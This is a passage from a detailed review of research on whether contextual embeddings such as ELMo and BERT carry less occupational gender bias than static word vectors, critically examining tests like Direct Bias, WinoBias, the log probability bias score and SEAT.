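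Swapping the figures affects the comparison with debiased static vectors most. It makes ELMo appear nearly 13 percentage points better, but the actual gap is 3.3 points, and ELMo's worst run, at 88.43%, was almost level with the debiased vectors. Correcting the mistake increases ELMo's advantage over the original vectors from 3.3 points to nearly 13.

### The neighbour test, and the same tests on other texts

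On the remaining test, ELMo did worse than both static embeddings. Basta and colleagues found each profession's nearest neighbours among the other professions, counted how many were stereotypically female or male, and compared this with the profession's original bias. The correlation averaged 0.89 for ELMo (range 0.801 to 0.961), compared with 0.747 for the original static vectors (printed as 0.774, probably by mistake) and 0.606 for the debiased ones. On this measure, stereotypically female jobs such as "nanny" cluster more closely with other such jobs in ELMo than in word2vec.

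This would be strong evidence against the view if the test were reliable, but later work by the first author gives reason to doubt that it is. Basta's doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing* (2022), repeats the five tests on ELMo with sentences from four sources: TED talks, news, medical texts from PubMed and the proceedings of the European Parliament. For the neighbour test, Basta examined the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 200 strongly stereotyped professions. The figures below are for ELMo's top layer.

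| Source of sentences | Direct Bias | Clustering | Classifier | Neighbour correlation | Professions found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.031 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 0.160 | 144 |
| News | 0.028 | 66.4% | 83% | 0.971 | 114 |
| PubMed | 0.021 | 79.4% | 85.2% | 1 | 68 |
| European Parliament | 0.05 | 68.4% | 86% | 0.919 | 142 |

Only 68 of the professions occurred in the PubMed text, so each had 67 possible neighbours, and all of them counted among its 100 nearest regardless of their vectors. The perfect correlation is therefore not evidence about ELMo. The news text has nearly the same problem. It contains 114 professions, so the 100 nearest neighbours of each exclude only the 13 furthest away. Basta concludes that researchers should discard the test when a text contains few professions.

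The 2019 paper does not state how many neighbours it used, so the 0.89 figure may have the same flaw. Comparing it with the static figures is risky either way, because Gonen and Goldberg looked for neighbours in a vocabulary of 26,189 words, not just professions. Setting this test aside removes the clearest result against the view that contextual embeddings are less biased.

The other columns give the view mixed support. Clustering scores are low except in PubMed, where the ten runs differed by as much as 22 percentage points. In the news text, ELMo's clusters scored 66.4%, not far above the 58% that calling every word male would have scored, since 58% of the listed words leaned male. However, the classifier recovered the original lean at least 83% of the time with every source.

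Direct Bias more than doubled from the PubMed text to the European Parliament text, which shows how much a contextual score depends on the sentences used. This is partly because Basta averaged over sentences, so common occupations count more. "Citizen" appears 2,408 times in the parliamentary text and "judge" 1,071 times. The word2vec score of 0.08 gives each occupation equal weight instead.

Basta also tested ELMo in Spanish, where Direct Bias was 0.12 for feminine job titles and 0.06 for masculine ones. Spanish job titles have grammatical gender, so it is hard to tell how much of this is stereotype. Basta tried to subtract a direction for grammatical gender first, but the method for finding it classified nouns correctly only 45% to 65% of the time, so much of its effect probably remained.

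### Whether changing sentences dilute the stereotype

Basta and colleagues suggest that ELMo's Direct Bias is probably lower because an occupation word has a different vector in each sentence. They describe this as an advantage of contextual embeddings. But this variation alone can't lower Direct Bias.

Direct Bias ignores the sign of each cosine, so leanings in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose that "nurse" has a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction in a static embedding, and cosines of 0.20 and −0.04 in two sentences in a contextual model. The ordinary average of the two is still 0.08, but the average without signs is 0.12. In general, if an occupation has cosines c₁ to cₙ in n sentences, then

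(1/n) Σ |cᵢ| ≥ |(1/n) Σ cᵢ|

Spreading the cosines out can't lower Direct Bias and may raise it, so the explanation holds only if the cosine in a typical sentence is smaller.

This could happen if the sentence adds information unrelated to gender. Suppose the gender part of a vector has length 0.08 and the whole vector has length 1, which gives a cosine of 0.08. If the sentence adds enough in other directions to bring the total length to 2.67, the cosine falls to 0.03, although the gender part is unchanged. The stereotype would make up a smaller share of the vector, but a program could still learn to use it, which would fit the classifier's success.

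The other possibility is that the gender part itself shrinks when a sentence gives no clue to the person's gender. The model would then really associate the occupation less with gender, which is probably what a reader of the claim would assume. Direct Bias can't distinguish the two possibilities, because it measures only the angle.

ELMo's lowest layer allows a rough check of whether dilution explains the low score. That layer builds a word's vector from spelling alone, so the vector is the same in every sentence. If the low score came from vectors changing between sentences, Direct Bias should be clearly higher in that layer than in the two above it. Basta tried all three layers for the thesis and found only slight differences, but published results only for the top layer and for the three joined together. This is evidence against dilution, but it is weak without the separate figures. ELMo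 and word2vec also differ in training text and training method, and either could account for some of the gap.

### Less biased "even when the latter are debiased"

Basta and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings suggest contextual embeddings are "less biased than standard ones even when the latter are debiased". They are much more cautious in the conclusion, where they write that the study "can not draw clear conclusions" on whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, though they see a tendency towards reducing it. They list the gender direction, Direct Bias and clustering as signs of less bias, but say that contextual embeddings "preserve and even amplify" bias in other respects, citing the classifier and the neighbour test.

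The comparison with debiased embeddings is the weaker half of the abstract's claim. Hard debiasing sets the projection of every neutral word on the gender direction to zero, so the debiased vectors for neutral occupations have a Direct Bias of zero. ELMo's 0.03 is lower than the original vectors' 0.08 but higher than zero, so Direct Bias would rank the debiased static embedding as less biased than ELMo. Few researchers would accept that ranking, because Gonen and Goldberg found that much of the pattern remained after debiasing. But rejecting it means that Direct Bias can't be used as evidence that ELMo is less biased than debiased vectors.

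Basta and colleagues don't report how dominant the gender direction is after debiasing, so "even when debiased" depends on the other three tests. ELMo did much better than the debiased vectors on clustering, though the word list favoured it, and slightly better on classification once the swapped figures are corrected, but considerably worse on the neighbour test. The claim that ELMo is less biased than the *original* word2vec vectors is better supported, because only the neighbour test contradicts it.

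### How researchers have cited the result

The original team moved away from the claim in later work. In *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings* (2020), Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas extended the study to more kinds of text, to ELMo's separate layers and to Spanish. The abstract concentrates on the strengths and limits of the tests and does not repeat that contextual embeddings are less biased. In a 2022 thesis, Basta concluded that gender bias is "encoded strongly" in contextual embeddings of professions and stereotyped nouns. The measurements had hardly changed. Direct Bias was still between 0.02 and 0.05, and the classifier was still right about 85% of the time, but Basta now focused much more on whether ELMo contains bias than on how that bias compares with word2vec's.

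Basta's advice on which tests to use also changed. In 2019 the team recommended that future work concentrate on the classifier and the neighbour test, because these showed the most bias. The thesis describes the gender direction and Direct Bias as the most reliable tests, and says researchers can sometimes discard the neighbour test.

Other researchers have cited the 2019 paper for opposite conclusions. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, cite it for the finding that contextual embeddings are less biased than traditional ones, but immediately add that gender bias still strongly affects systems built on such models. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, cite it alongside Zhao and colleagues as evidence that contextual embeddings encode biases "just like standard word embeddings". The paper's conclusion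 could support either summary, but neither conveys that the results were mixed.

Both groups then tested BERT rather than assume that the ELMo result applied to it. They measured how an occupation changes the probability that BERT fills a blank with words such as "he" and "she", and found gender bias. This does not show whether the bias is weaker than word2vec's, because static embeddings don't fill in blanks and so have no comparable score.

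The result was still being cited years later. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, report the figures of 0.03 and 0.08 and correctly attribute the first to ELMo. They also mention the clustering and classification tests, but not the neighbour test on which ELMo did worse. The broader claim that contextual models have gender bias is less controversial. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of how BERT handles explicit gender cues, treats bias in both ELMo and BERT as established.

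Hossain and colleagues tested BERT and several related models with blanks in sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each of 60 occupations, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" over 51 sentences, then averaged the absolute values of the results. The smaller BERT model scored 1.27, meaning one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other. The score doesn't correct for any general preference for "he", so part of it may have little to do with occupations. They also explored cosine measures and Direct Bias, and concluded that cosine methods were insufficient for detecting bias in contextual embeddings. They give no Direct Bias figure for BERT to compare with ELMo's 0.03.

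## The view that contextual models keep the bias

Researchers who hold that contextual models keep the bias have mostly tested models in use rather than disputing the low cosines found in ELMo. They build a system on a model's vectors or have the model fill in a blank. ELMo and BERT both show clear gender bias in such tests. It is much harder to say whether they show less of it than static embeddings, and few of the studies compare them directly.

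### Gender in ELMo's training text and vectors

Zhao and colleagues began with the text ELMo learned from, a large collection of news called the One Billion Word Benchmark. It contains about 5.3 million male pronouns ("he", "his" and "him") and 1.6 million female ones ("she" and "her"). They also counted how often these pronouns appear together with stereotypically male and female occupations:

| | With male-stereotyped occupations | With female-stereotyped occupations |
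|---|---|---|
| Male pronouns | 170,000 | 81,000 |
| Female pronouns | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Male pronouns make up 77% of all the pronouns in the text, 84% of those that appear with male-stereotyped occupations and 69% of those that appear with female-stereotyped ones. Even the female-stereotyped occupations therefore appear with male pronouns more than twice as often as with female ones. This doesn't mean that the text presents nursing as men's work, because male pronouns are more common everywhere. The text has both a general surplus of male pronouns and a stereotype about who does which job. A test of a contextual model can pick up either, and the two are easy to confuse.

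Zhao and colleagues found two gender directions in ELMo's occupation vectors, which suggests that these vectors reflect the occupation's gender stereotype as well as the pronoun in the sentence. Basta and colleagues found only one dominant direction in the same model, probably because they compared the vectors of words such as "he" and "she", which carry no occupational stereotype. However, the only evidence that the second direction represents stereotypes is a plot of a few sentence pairs.

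Zhao and colleagues also tested how well an occupation word's vector reflects the gender stated elsewhere in the sentence. They collected sentences in which a gendered word refers to the same person as an occupation word, as in "the engineer went back to her home". They trained a classifier on 539 of these sentences and tested it on 62, adding gender-swapped copies so that both genders were equally common. The classifier correctly identified the person's gender from the occupation word's vector alone in 95.1% of male contexts and 80.6% of female ones.

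The difference between the two figures is a problem, although the high accuracy is not, since the sentence states the person's gender. A system that relied on these vectors would mistake about one woman in five for a man, but only one man in twenty for a woman. The test was small, though. If each gender had 62 test sentences, the percentages correspond to about 59 correct answers for men and 50 for women, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 to 26 points. ELMo probably represents women less reliably, but this experiment can't show by how much.

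### How the WinoBias test works

The best-known test of occupational bias in a working system uses coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In the sentence "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake," "she" refers to the secretary, and "he" would too if it replaced "she". The version with "she" is *pro-stereotypical*, because the correct answer matches the gender commonly associated with secretaries, and the version with "he" is *anti-stereotypical*. A system that relied on stereotypes would get the first right but choose the developer in the second, while a system that ignored them would do equally well on both.

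Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 such sentences covering 40 occupations. They classed an occupation as stereotypically female if most of its workers were women according to US employment figures. "Editor", at 52% women, counts as female and "salesperson", at 48%, as male, although few people can have strong expectations about the gender of either. Including such near-even occupations probably makes the measured bias smaller than it would be with only strongly stereotyped ones, such as nurse and carpenter.

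In some of the sentences, such as the one about the developer, only the meaning shows who the pronoun refers to. In others, the grammar is enough. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the pronoun must refer to the housekeeper, because the sentence would need "himself" to refer to the carpenter.

A system passes WinoBias if it does equally well on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system that fails is biased, but one that passes may still be. All three systems they tested in 2018 failed. An older system that used hand-written rules had the largest gap, so a coreference system can have this bias without learning it from word embeddings.

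### ELMo's results on WinoBias

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues compared a coreference system that used GloVe with a newer one that used both GloVe and ELMo. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a system makes wrong links or misses correct ones.

| System | Meaning only: pro | Anti | Gap | Grammar helps: pro | Anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
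| GloVe and ELMo | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 | 93.0 | 85.9 | 7.1 |
| GloVe, gender-swapped training | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, gender-swapped training | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 1.2 |

The gap was 3 points larger with ELMo than with GloVe in cases that only meaning could resolve, and a little over 6 points smaller in cases where grammar helped. The average of the two gaps fell slightly, from about 20 points to 18. These results show that a system built on ELMo is biased, but not that it is more biased than one built on GloVe.

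On the harder sentences, the ELMo system's gap is 29.6 points, about 11% larger than the GloVe system's 26.6. The paper's introduction states that the ELMo system's disparity is "nearly 30% higher" than the GloVe system's, but 29.6 points is the ELMo system's whole gap, not the difference between the two systems. The significance tests compare pro- with anti-stereotypical sentences within each system, so they don't show whether the 3-point difference between the systems is more than chance.

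Adding ELMo raised the scores unevenly. On sentences that depend on meaning, the pro-stereotypical score rose by 3.1 points and the anti-stereotypical score by only 0.1. On sentences where grammar helped, the anti-stereotypical score rose by 10.7 points. A plausible explanation is that the system relies on the stereotype when it has no better evidence. ELMo seems to have improved the system's use of grammar, so it relied on the stereotype in fewer sentences, but it seems to have helped little with sentences that depend on meaning.

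The gender-swapped training removed nearly all of the gap. Zhao and colleagues made a copy of the coreference system's training text with the genders swapped, and trained the system on both versions. They also replaced the GloVe vectors with debiased ones. The anti-stereotypical score on the harder sentences rose from 49.5 to 64.9, while the pro-stereotypical score fell from 79.1 to 65.9 because guessing by gender no longer helped the system. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than two points.

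They did not retrain ELMo, so its vectors must still have contained whatever gender associations they had before. The coreference system had learned not to use them. A WinoBias gap therefore depends on the system's training text as well as on the embedding. Zhao and colleagues had found in 2018 that over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in the original, unswapped text were men.

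Much of the bias in the "ELMo system" may have come through GloVe, the static embedding that it also used. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues averaged each word's vectors with those from a gender-swapped copy of the test sentence, without retraining anything. Doing this for only the GloVe vectors cut the gap on the harder sentences from 29.6 to about 14 points. Doing it for the ELMo vectors as well cut the gap only a little more, to 11.1.

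Stereotypes also affect results more on WinoBias than on ordinary text, because its sentences contain few other clues and half of them are written so that following the stereotype gives the wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary test text, the GloVe system's score changed only from 66.4 to 65.9. The longer passages in that text usually gave the system better evidence than stereotypes.

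### The same test on large language models

Researchers still use WinoBias to test large language models, which are also contextual. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked five open models which of two people a pronoun referred to. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered correctly on 89.0% of pro-stereotypical sentences and 59.8% of anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 29.2 points. The gap was 16.0 points for a Mistral model, and for three sizes of Qwen2.5 it fell from 20.0 to 11.5 to 6.7 points as model size increased. These figures measure accuracy on a two-way choice, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores for ELMo, but they show that a large gap can persist in a much more capable model.

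Marcuzzi and colleagues then added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and misspellings. Every model lost more accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones. With about 30% of the words affected, Llama's accuracy fell by 4 points on pro-stereotypical sentences and by 9 on anti-stereotypical ones. The Mistral model answered the clean version of the sentence about the carpenter and the housekeeper correctly every time. In a garbled version, it usually chose the carpenter for "him", and one of its explanations was that a housekeeper is typically female. The ELMo results showed the same pattern, with the largest gap when grammar did not help.

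The newest and largest models may do better, since the gap was smaller in larger Qwen models. But good scores call for some caution. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests, warns that WinoBias is so well known that modern models may have seen it in training.

### The log probability bias score

A coreference system adds its own training data and design to the embedding, so the source of a bias is hard to trace. Kurita and colleagues avoided this problem by testing BERT on filling in blanks, the task it had learned in training. Their *log probability bias score* measures how much an occupation raises the probability of "he" compared with "she".

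To score "programmer", the researcher first gives BERT the sentence "___ is a programmer" and records the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. BERT may prefer "he" whatever the occupation, so the next step is to blank out the occupation as well. The probabilities of "he" and "she" at the start of "___ is a ___" are called the *priors*. The researcher then divides each pronoun's probability by its prior, takes the natural logarithm, and subtracts the result for "she" from the result for "he":

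score = log(P(he | occupation) / P(he)) − log(P(she | occupation) / P(she))

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is a programmer" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "___ is a ___" (prior) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.29 | −0.69 |

The score is 0.29 − (−0.69), or about 0.98. A positive score means that the occupation leans male, a negative score means that it leans female, and a score of zero means that it makes no difference. "He" is 1.5 times as probable as "she" when the occupation is blank and 4 times as probable with "programmer", so the word "programmer" multiplies the odds of "he" by 4 / 1.5, or about 2.67. The score is the natural logarithm of this factor.

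An occupation can therefore have a female score even if BERT gives "he" a higher probability than "she". If BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.35 and "she" 0.30 for another job, that job's score would be about −0.25, because "he" is favored by less than usual. The pronoun counts from ELMo's training text are adjusted in the same way. Female-stereotyped occupations appear mostly with male pronouns, but dividing by the overall ratio of male to female pronouns gives them a score of −0.39, compared with 0.44 for male-stereotyped ones.

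### Comparing the score with WEAT

Kurita and colleagues used the score to repeat several of the association tests that Caliskan and colleagues had run on GloVe. They also ran WEAT itself on BERT, using vectors from the model's last layer and short sentences such as "T is A", where T and A stand for the words being tested. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01.

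| Association | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Men with career, women with family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

WEAT showed no significant associations in BERT, including in a test on European American and African American names that the table leaves out. The method probably works poorly on BERT's vectors, so these results probably don't mean that BERT has little bias. Any good model of English should associate flowers with pleasant words more than it does insects, but the table shows no significant result for BERT on that test either. Others had already found that a version of WEAT for whole sentences worked poorly on BERT.

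The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the two methods used different words for men and women. WEAT used the original lists, which for the career test consist of first names, minus any words missing from BERT's vocabulary. For the new score, Kurita and colleagues used "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women", because many of the original words made the blank-filling sentences ungrammatical. The new score may have succeeded partly because these words are much more frequent and more clearly gendered than a list of names. WEAT still found significant associations with career and science in GloVe with the shortened lists, so losing words was not its main problem.

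To test significance, WEAT shuffles the words for men and women, whereas the new test shuffles the words for topics such as career and family. One also can't conclude from the effect sizes, 1.13 for BERT and 1.81 for GloVe, that BERT is less biased about careers, because each is divided by the variation among a different set of words.

### The preference for "he"

To test occupations, Kurita and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-paid entries from a list of public employees in Montgomery County, Maryland. In BERT, 88.5% of the job titles had a stronger association with "he" than with "she". They didn't report a figure for low-paid jobs, so the result doesn't show whether BERT associates well-paid work with men more than other work. Most of the other kinds of words they tested also leaned male, including 84.0% of work skills, 80.0% of positive personality traits and 78.9% of negative ones.

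If about 80% of adjectives lean male, whether flattering or not, the figure for well-paid jobs is only about 8 or 9 percentage points above what an arbitrary list of words might produce. The correction for BERT's general preference for "he" is evidently incomplete. It removes that preference when the last word of the sentence is missing, but filling in almost any word seems to make "he" more likely.

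Kurita and colleagues also found a difference in a working system, a small classifier trained on BERT's vectors to decide which of two named people a pronoun referred to, if either. The training data contained 1,000 pronouns of each gender, and slightly fewer of the female ones referred to neither person. Even so, the classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, a statistically significant difference. The test used names rather than occupations, but it suggests that systems built on BERT identify women less reliably than men, as the small classifier test had suggested for ELMo.

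The blank-filling method requires the researcher to choose the sentences, a weakness that no correction for priors can remove. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) criticises Kurita and colleagues' score, among other measures, on these grounds. Researchers have nevertheless used the score widely, including on clinical language models.

### BERT and the workforce

Bartl and colleagues improved on the county salary list by choosing occupations from US employment figures for 2019. They took 20 occupations with hardly any women, 20 with hardly any men and 20 with about equal numbers, and put each into five sentences such as "___ applied for the position of ___". They used 18 words and phrases for men and women, including "my mother" and "my son", rather than only "he" and "she". They reported the logarithms for female and male words separately, and subtracting one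 from the other gives the log probability bias score.

| Occupations | Share of women | Female words | Male words | Score | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 0.7–3.3% | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Balanced | 48.5–53.3% | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Mostly female | 88.3–98.7% | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 | −0.50 |

BERT's associations broadly follow the workforce, with male-dominated occupations scoring well above zero and female-dominated ones well below. If BERT only reflected employment, balanced occupations would score about zero, but they score 0.40, which means they raise the odds of a male word by roughly half. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the default worker is male unless the job is one that women typically do. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no bias for balanced occupations in the Google News vectors. The two studies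 measured bias too differently to show that BERT is worse, but their results don't support the idea that contextual models are more neutral.

Individual occupations varied considerably around these averages. "Nurse" and "receptionist" had strong female associations, while "dental hygienist" and "paralegal" had hardly any, although nearly all the people in these jobs are women. "Taper" gave odd results because the word appears in BERT's training text more often in the sense of getting narrower than as a job title.

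The last column shows the effect of further training on about 4,450 Wikipedia passages in which Bartl and colleagues had swapped the genders. The male lean of the mostly male and balanced occupations disappeared, and the female lean of the mostly female ones fell by more than half. Most of the change came from the female words. Before the extra training, an occupation could greatly raise or lower their probability, whereas the probability of the male words barely changed unless the job was typically female.

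The score failed in German. Bartl and colleagues translated the sentences and tested a German BERT, and all three groups of occupations scored nearly the same, averaging about 2.1 for female words and 1.4 for male ones. German has separate job titles for men and women, often formed by adding "-in" for a woman. A feminine job title already shows that the blank stands for a woman, so the model only has to make the grammar agree. The score therefore measures grammatical agreement, which is much the same for plumbers and nurses. Female words score higher because the feminine form is more specific, while the masculine form can also serve as a general term.

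*GRUFF* (2026), a later test of German pronouns, found that occupational biases differ substantially between grammatical cases within the same model, and also between models. A researcher who tests only the German equivalents of "he" and "she" could therefore rank occupations differently from one who tests "him" and "her".

A general preference for one gender and a stereotype about particular occupations can also change independently during training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3, an open language model, to write short life stories about workers whose gender they didn't specify. They tested the original model and then retested it after each of three later stages of training, which teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The odds that the model would make the worker a woman rose at every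 stage, to 3.14 times their original level, and the share of women exceeded the share in the US workforce for all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the model still associated the same occupations with men or women relative to one another, which a test that only counted men and women overall would have missed.

### How the bias forms during training

Most contextual models contain a static embedding. BERT first looks up one fixed vector for each word piece, and its layers then modify that vector using the rest of the sentence. If the starting vector for "nurse" leans female, that lean will remain unless the later layers remove it.

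van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, tested whether bias in these starting vectors affects a model's later output. They trained a recurrent network, the same general type as ELMo, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it along the way. After the first pass through the text, a classifier could already tell male from female words by their starting vectors about 85% of the time. After a few more passes, a single number in each vector was enough to do so with about 90% accuracy. This number mainly picked out female words, while the information that a word was male was spread over the rest of the vector.

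Occupations acquired a gender bias during the same period, common ones first. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. At the very start of training, an occupation's frequency was the best predictor of its bias. The correlation between bias and US employment figures rose later and levelled off at about 0.4.

van der Wal and colleagues then compared the network's output for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with its output for the same sentences about a man and about a woman. Occupations with a strong lean in their starting vectors tended to show the same lean here, with a correlation of about 0.6. When the researchers removed gender from the starting vectors, the bias in the output fell too, and the first three rounds of removal did little harm to the network's predictions. This is good evidence that bias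 in a static table passes into contextual vectors, at least in a small recurrent network.

A model's bias may not stabilize during training. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores from sentences like "___ works as a nurse" go up and down as BERT-style models train. A published model's score may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training it.

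### Whether the sentence can override the stereotype

In principle, contextual models can correct a stereotype when the sentence contradicts it. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, so that they would know exactly what was in the training data.

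To find a gender direction, they collected vectors for words such as "mother", "father", "king" and "queen" from many sentences and trained a classifier to draw a boundary between male and female words. Early in training, the classifier did no better than chance, but from about the twentieth pass through the books it was right over 90% of the time. Unlike in the recurrent network, no single number in the vectors was essential, and removing the most informative one made almost no difference.

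Klein and colleagues then ran 5,148 sentences of the form "X is a Y" through the finished model, where X is a man or a woman and Y an occupation. They recorded whether the occupation's vector fell on the side of the boundary that matched X's gender. It did in 82.5% of pro-stereotypical sentences but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones.

Dutch allows a closer look because many occupations have an unmarked form for anyone and a second form for women only, such as "verpleger" and "verpleegster" for a nurse. The last column of this table follows from the percentages that Klein and colleagues report.

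| Occupation | Subject | Form of the job title | Vector matches the subject | Vector on the male side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | Man | Unmarked | 93% | 93% |
| Mostly male | Woman | Unmarked | 9% | 91% |
| Mostly male | Woman | Female | 83% | 17% |
| Mostly female | Man | Unmarked | 40% | 40% |
| Mostly female | Woman | Unmarked | 60% | 40% |
| Mostly female | Woman | Female | 97% | 3% |

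When the job title had no female ending, changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. The vectors of mostly male occupations were on the male side 93% of the time with a male subject and 91% with a female one. For mostly female occupations, the figure was 40% with either subject. Only a female ending on the job title reliably moved the vector to the female side.

This doesn't prove that the model ignored the subject, because Klein and colleagues recorded which side of the boundary a vector was on, not how far it moved. If "plumber" scored 2.0 with "he" and 0.3 with "she", the pronoun would have had a large effect, but both vectors would count as male. The identical figures for the mostly female occupations make a large shift less likely, since those vectors fell on both sides of the boundary and a large shift should have moved some of them across.

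The choice of direction is a more serious limitation. A model may have more than one gender direction, as Zhao and colleagues found in ELMo. The Dutch boundary comes from male and female words, so it may capture word gender and miss information from the subject that the model stores elsewhere in the vector. Zhao and colleagues instead trained their classifier on occupation words, and it recovered a woman's gender from ELMo about 80% of the time. Klein and colleagues' formula for the score also leaves out the constant that positions the classifier's boundary, so zero on their scale may not be exactly halfway between male and female.

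The Dutch results only partly weaken the dilution explanation for ELMo's low cosines. They are evidence against the idea that a sentence replaces the stereotype with information about the particular person, but they don't show whether unrelated information shrinks the stereotype's share of the vector. Klein and colleagues measured position along the gender direction without dividing by the vector's length, so a vector for "plumber" with a diluted stereotype would still be on the male side.

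Tests of what models write suggest that models use an explicit pronoun more than the Dutch vectors imply. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested 37 versions of models, including BERT. They introduced a person with a pronoun, such as an accountant and "her" stomach, then left a blank for the pronoun in the next sentence about the accountant. Without the introduction, the models tended to prefer "he". With it, all of them chose the right pronoun more often than chance, and the best was right 95% of the time, although accuracy was significantly lower for "she" than for "he". But the models could have succeeded by copying the last pronoun. When Gautam and colleagues inserted one sentence about somebody else with a different pronoun, the models' accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on average, while people made almost no mistakes.

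In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such errors inside newer models. In one example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The stated pronoun is "they", the most recent is "she" and the stereotypical one is "he". Trinley and colleagues copied parts of a model's internal vectors from one text into another and checked whether its choice changed as expected. In all six models they examined this way, they found parts that carried each of the three influences. Across a larger group of models, a combination of the three accounted for at least 91% of the choices, and none explained the choices alone. The stated pronoun and the stereotype occupied overlapping parts of the vectors, so it may be difficult to remove the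 stereotype without damaging the model's record of the stated pronoun.

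## The view that the tests cannot rank the two kinds of model

A lower score shows that a contextual model is less biased than a static one only if the test works equally well on both. Researchers who take the third position in the dispute doubt that it does. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT for models that give each word a single vector. Anyone who applies it to ELMo or BERT has to choose which sentences to put the words in and which of the model's vectors to use. From 2019, several groups found that these choices can make a strong measured bias weak, or even reverse it.

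### Words in plain sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT to models that process whole sentences. The adapted test, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), puts each word from the original lists into short sentences that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" and "This is a friend". The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and SEAT applies WEAT's formula to these vectors. For BERT, the vector comes from a special marker at the start of the input that represents the whole sentence. For GPT, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word, it comes from the last word. For GloVe, it is the average of the words' vectors.

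May and colleagues also ran the tests with single words as the whole input. The table gives the effect sizes for two of them.

| Association | Input | GloVe | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | Single words | 1.81 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | Sentences | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | Single words | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
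| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | Sentences | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The single-word test evidently misses associations in BERT, because it finds almost no preference for flowers over insects. BERT's score of 0.21 for names and careers on that test is therefore weak evidence that it has almost none of GloVe's association between men and careers. The sentence version did find the preference for flowers, so its score of 0.08 for names and careers is stronger evidence.

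Other results from the sentence version are hard to believe, however. The test comparing mathematics with the arts and the test comparing science with the arts should give similar results. In GloVe they did, each with a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest the program could report. In BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for mathematics but 0.14 for science. Taken literally, these results mean that BERT clearly associates men with mathematics but may not associate them with science. GPT showed the opposite pattern, with p-values of 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

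A test about engineers gave equally erratic results. May and colleagues measured whether BERT associates men's names more than women's with words such as "competent" and "productive". The effect size was −0.81 for the words alone, 0.39 in plain sentences, and 1.17 in sentences such as "Amy is an engineer" and "The engineer is competent". The names and adjectives were the same each time, but the association ranged from leaning towards women to leaning strongly towards men. None of the three results was significant after correction for the number of tests.

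May and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The plain sentences may carry more meaning for the model than they do for a person, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models. They conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that it is absent. A high score is unlikely unless the model's vectors separate the groups of words. A low score could mean that the association is missing, that the test used the wrong vector, or that the angle between vectors doesn't reveal the association. They add that a complete lack of bias would be surprising, because these models learned from ordinary text with no control for bias.

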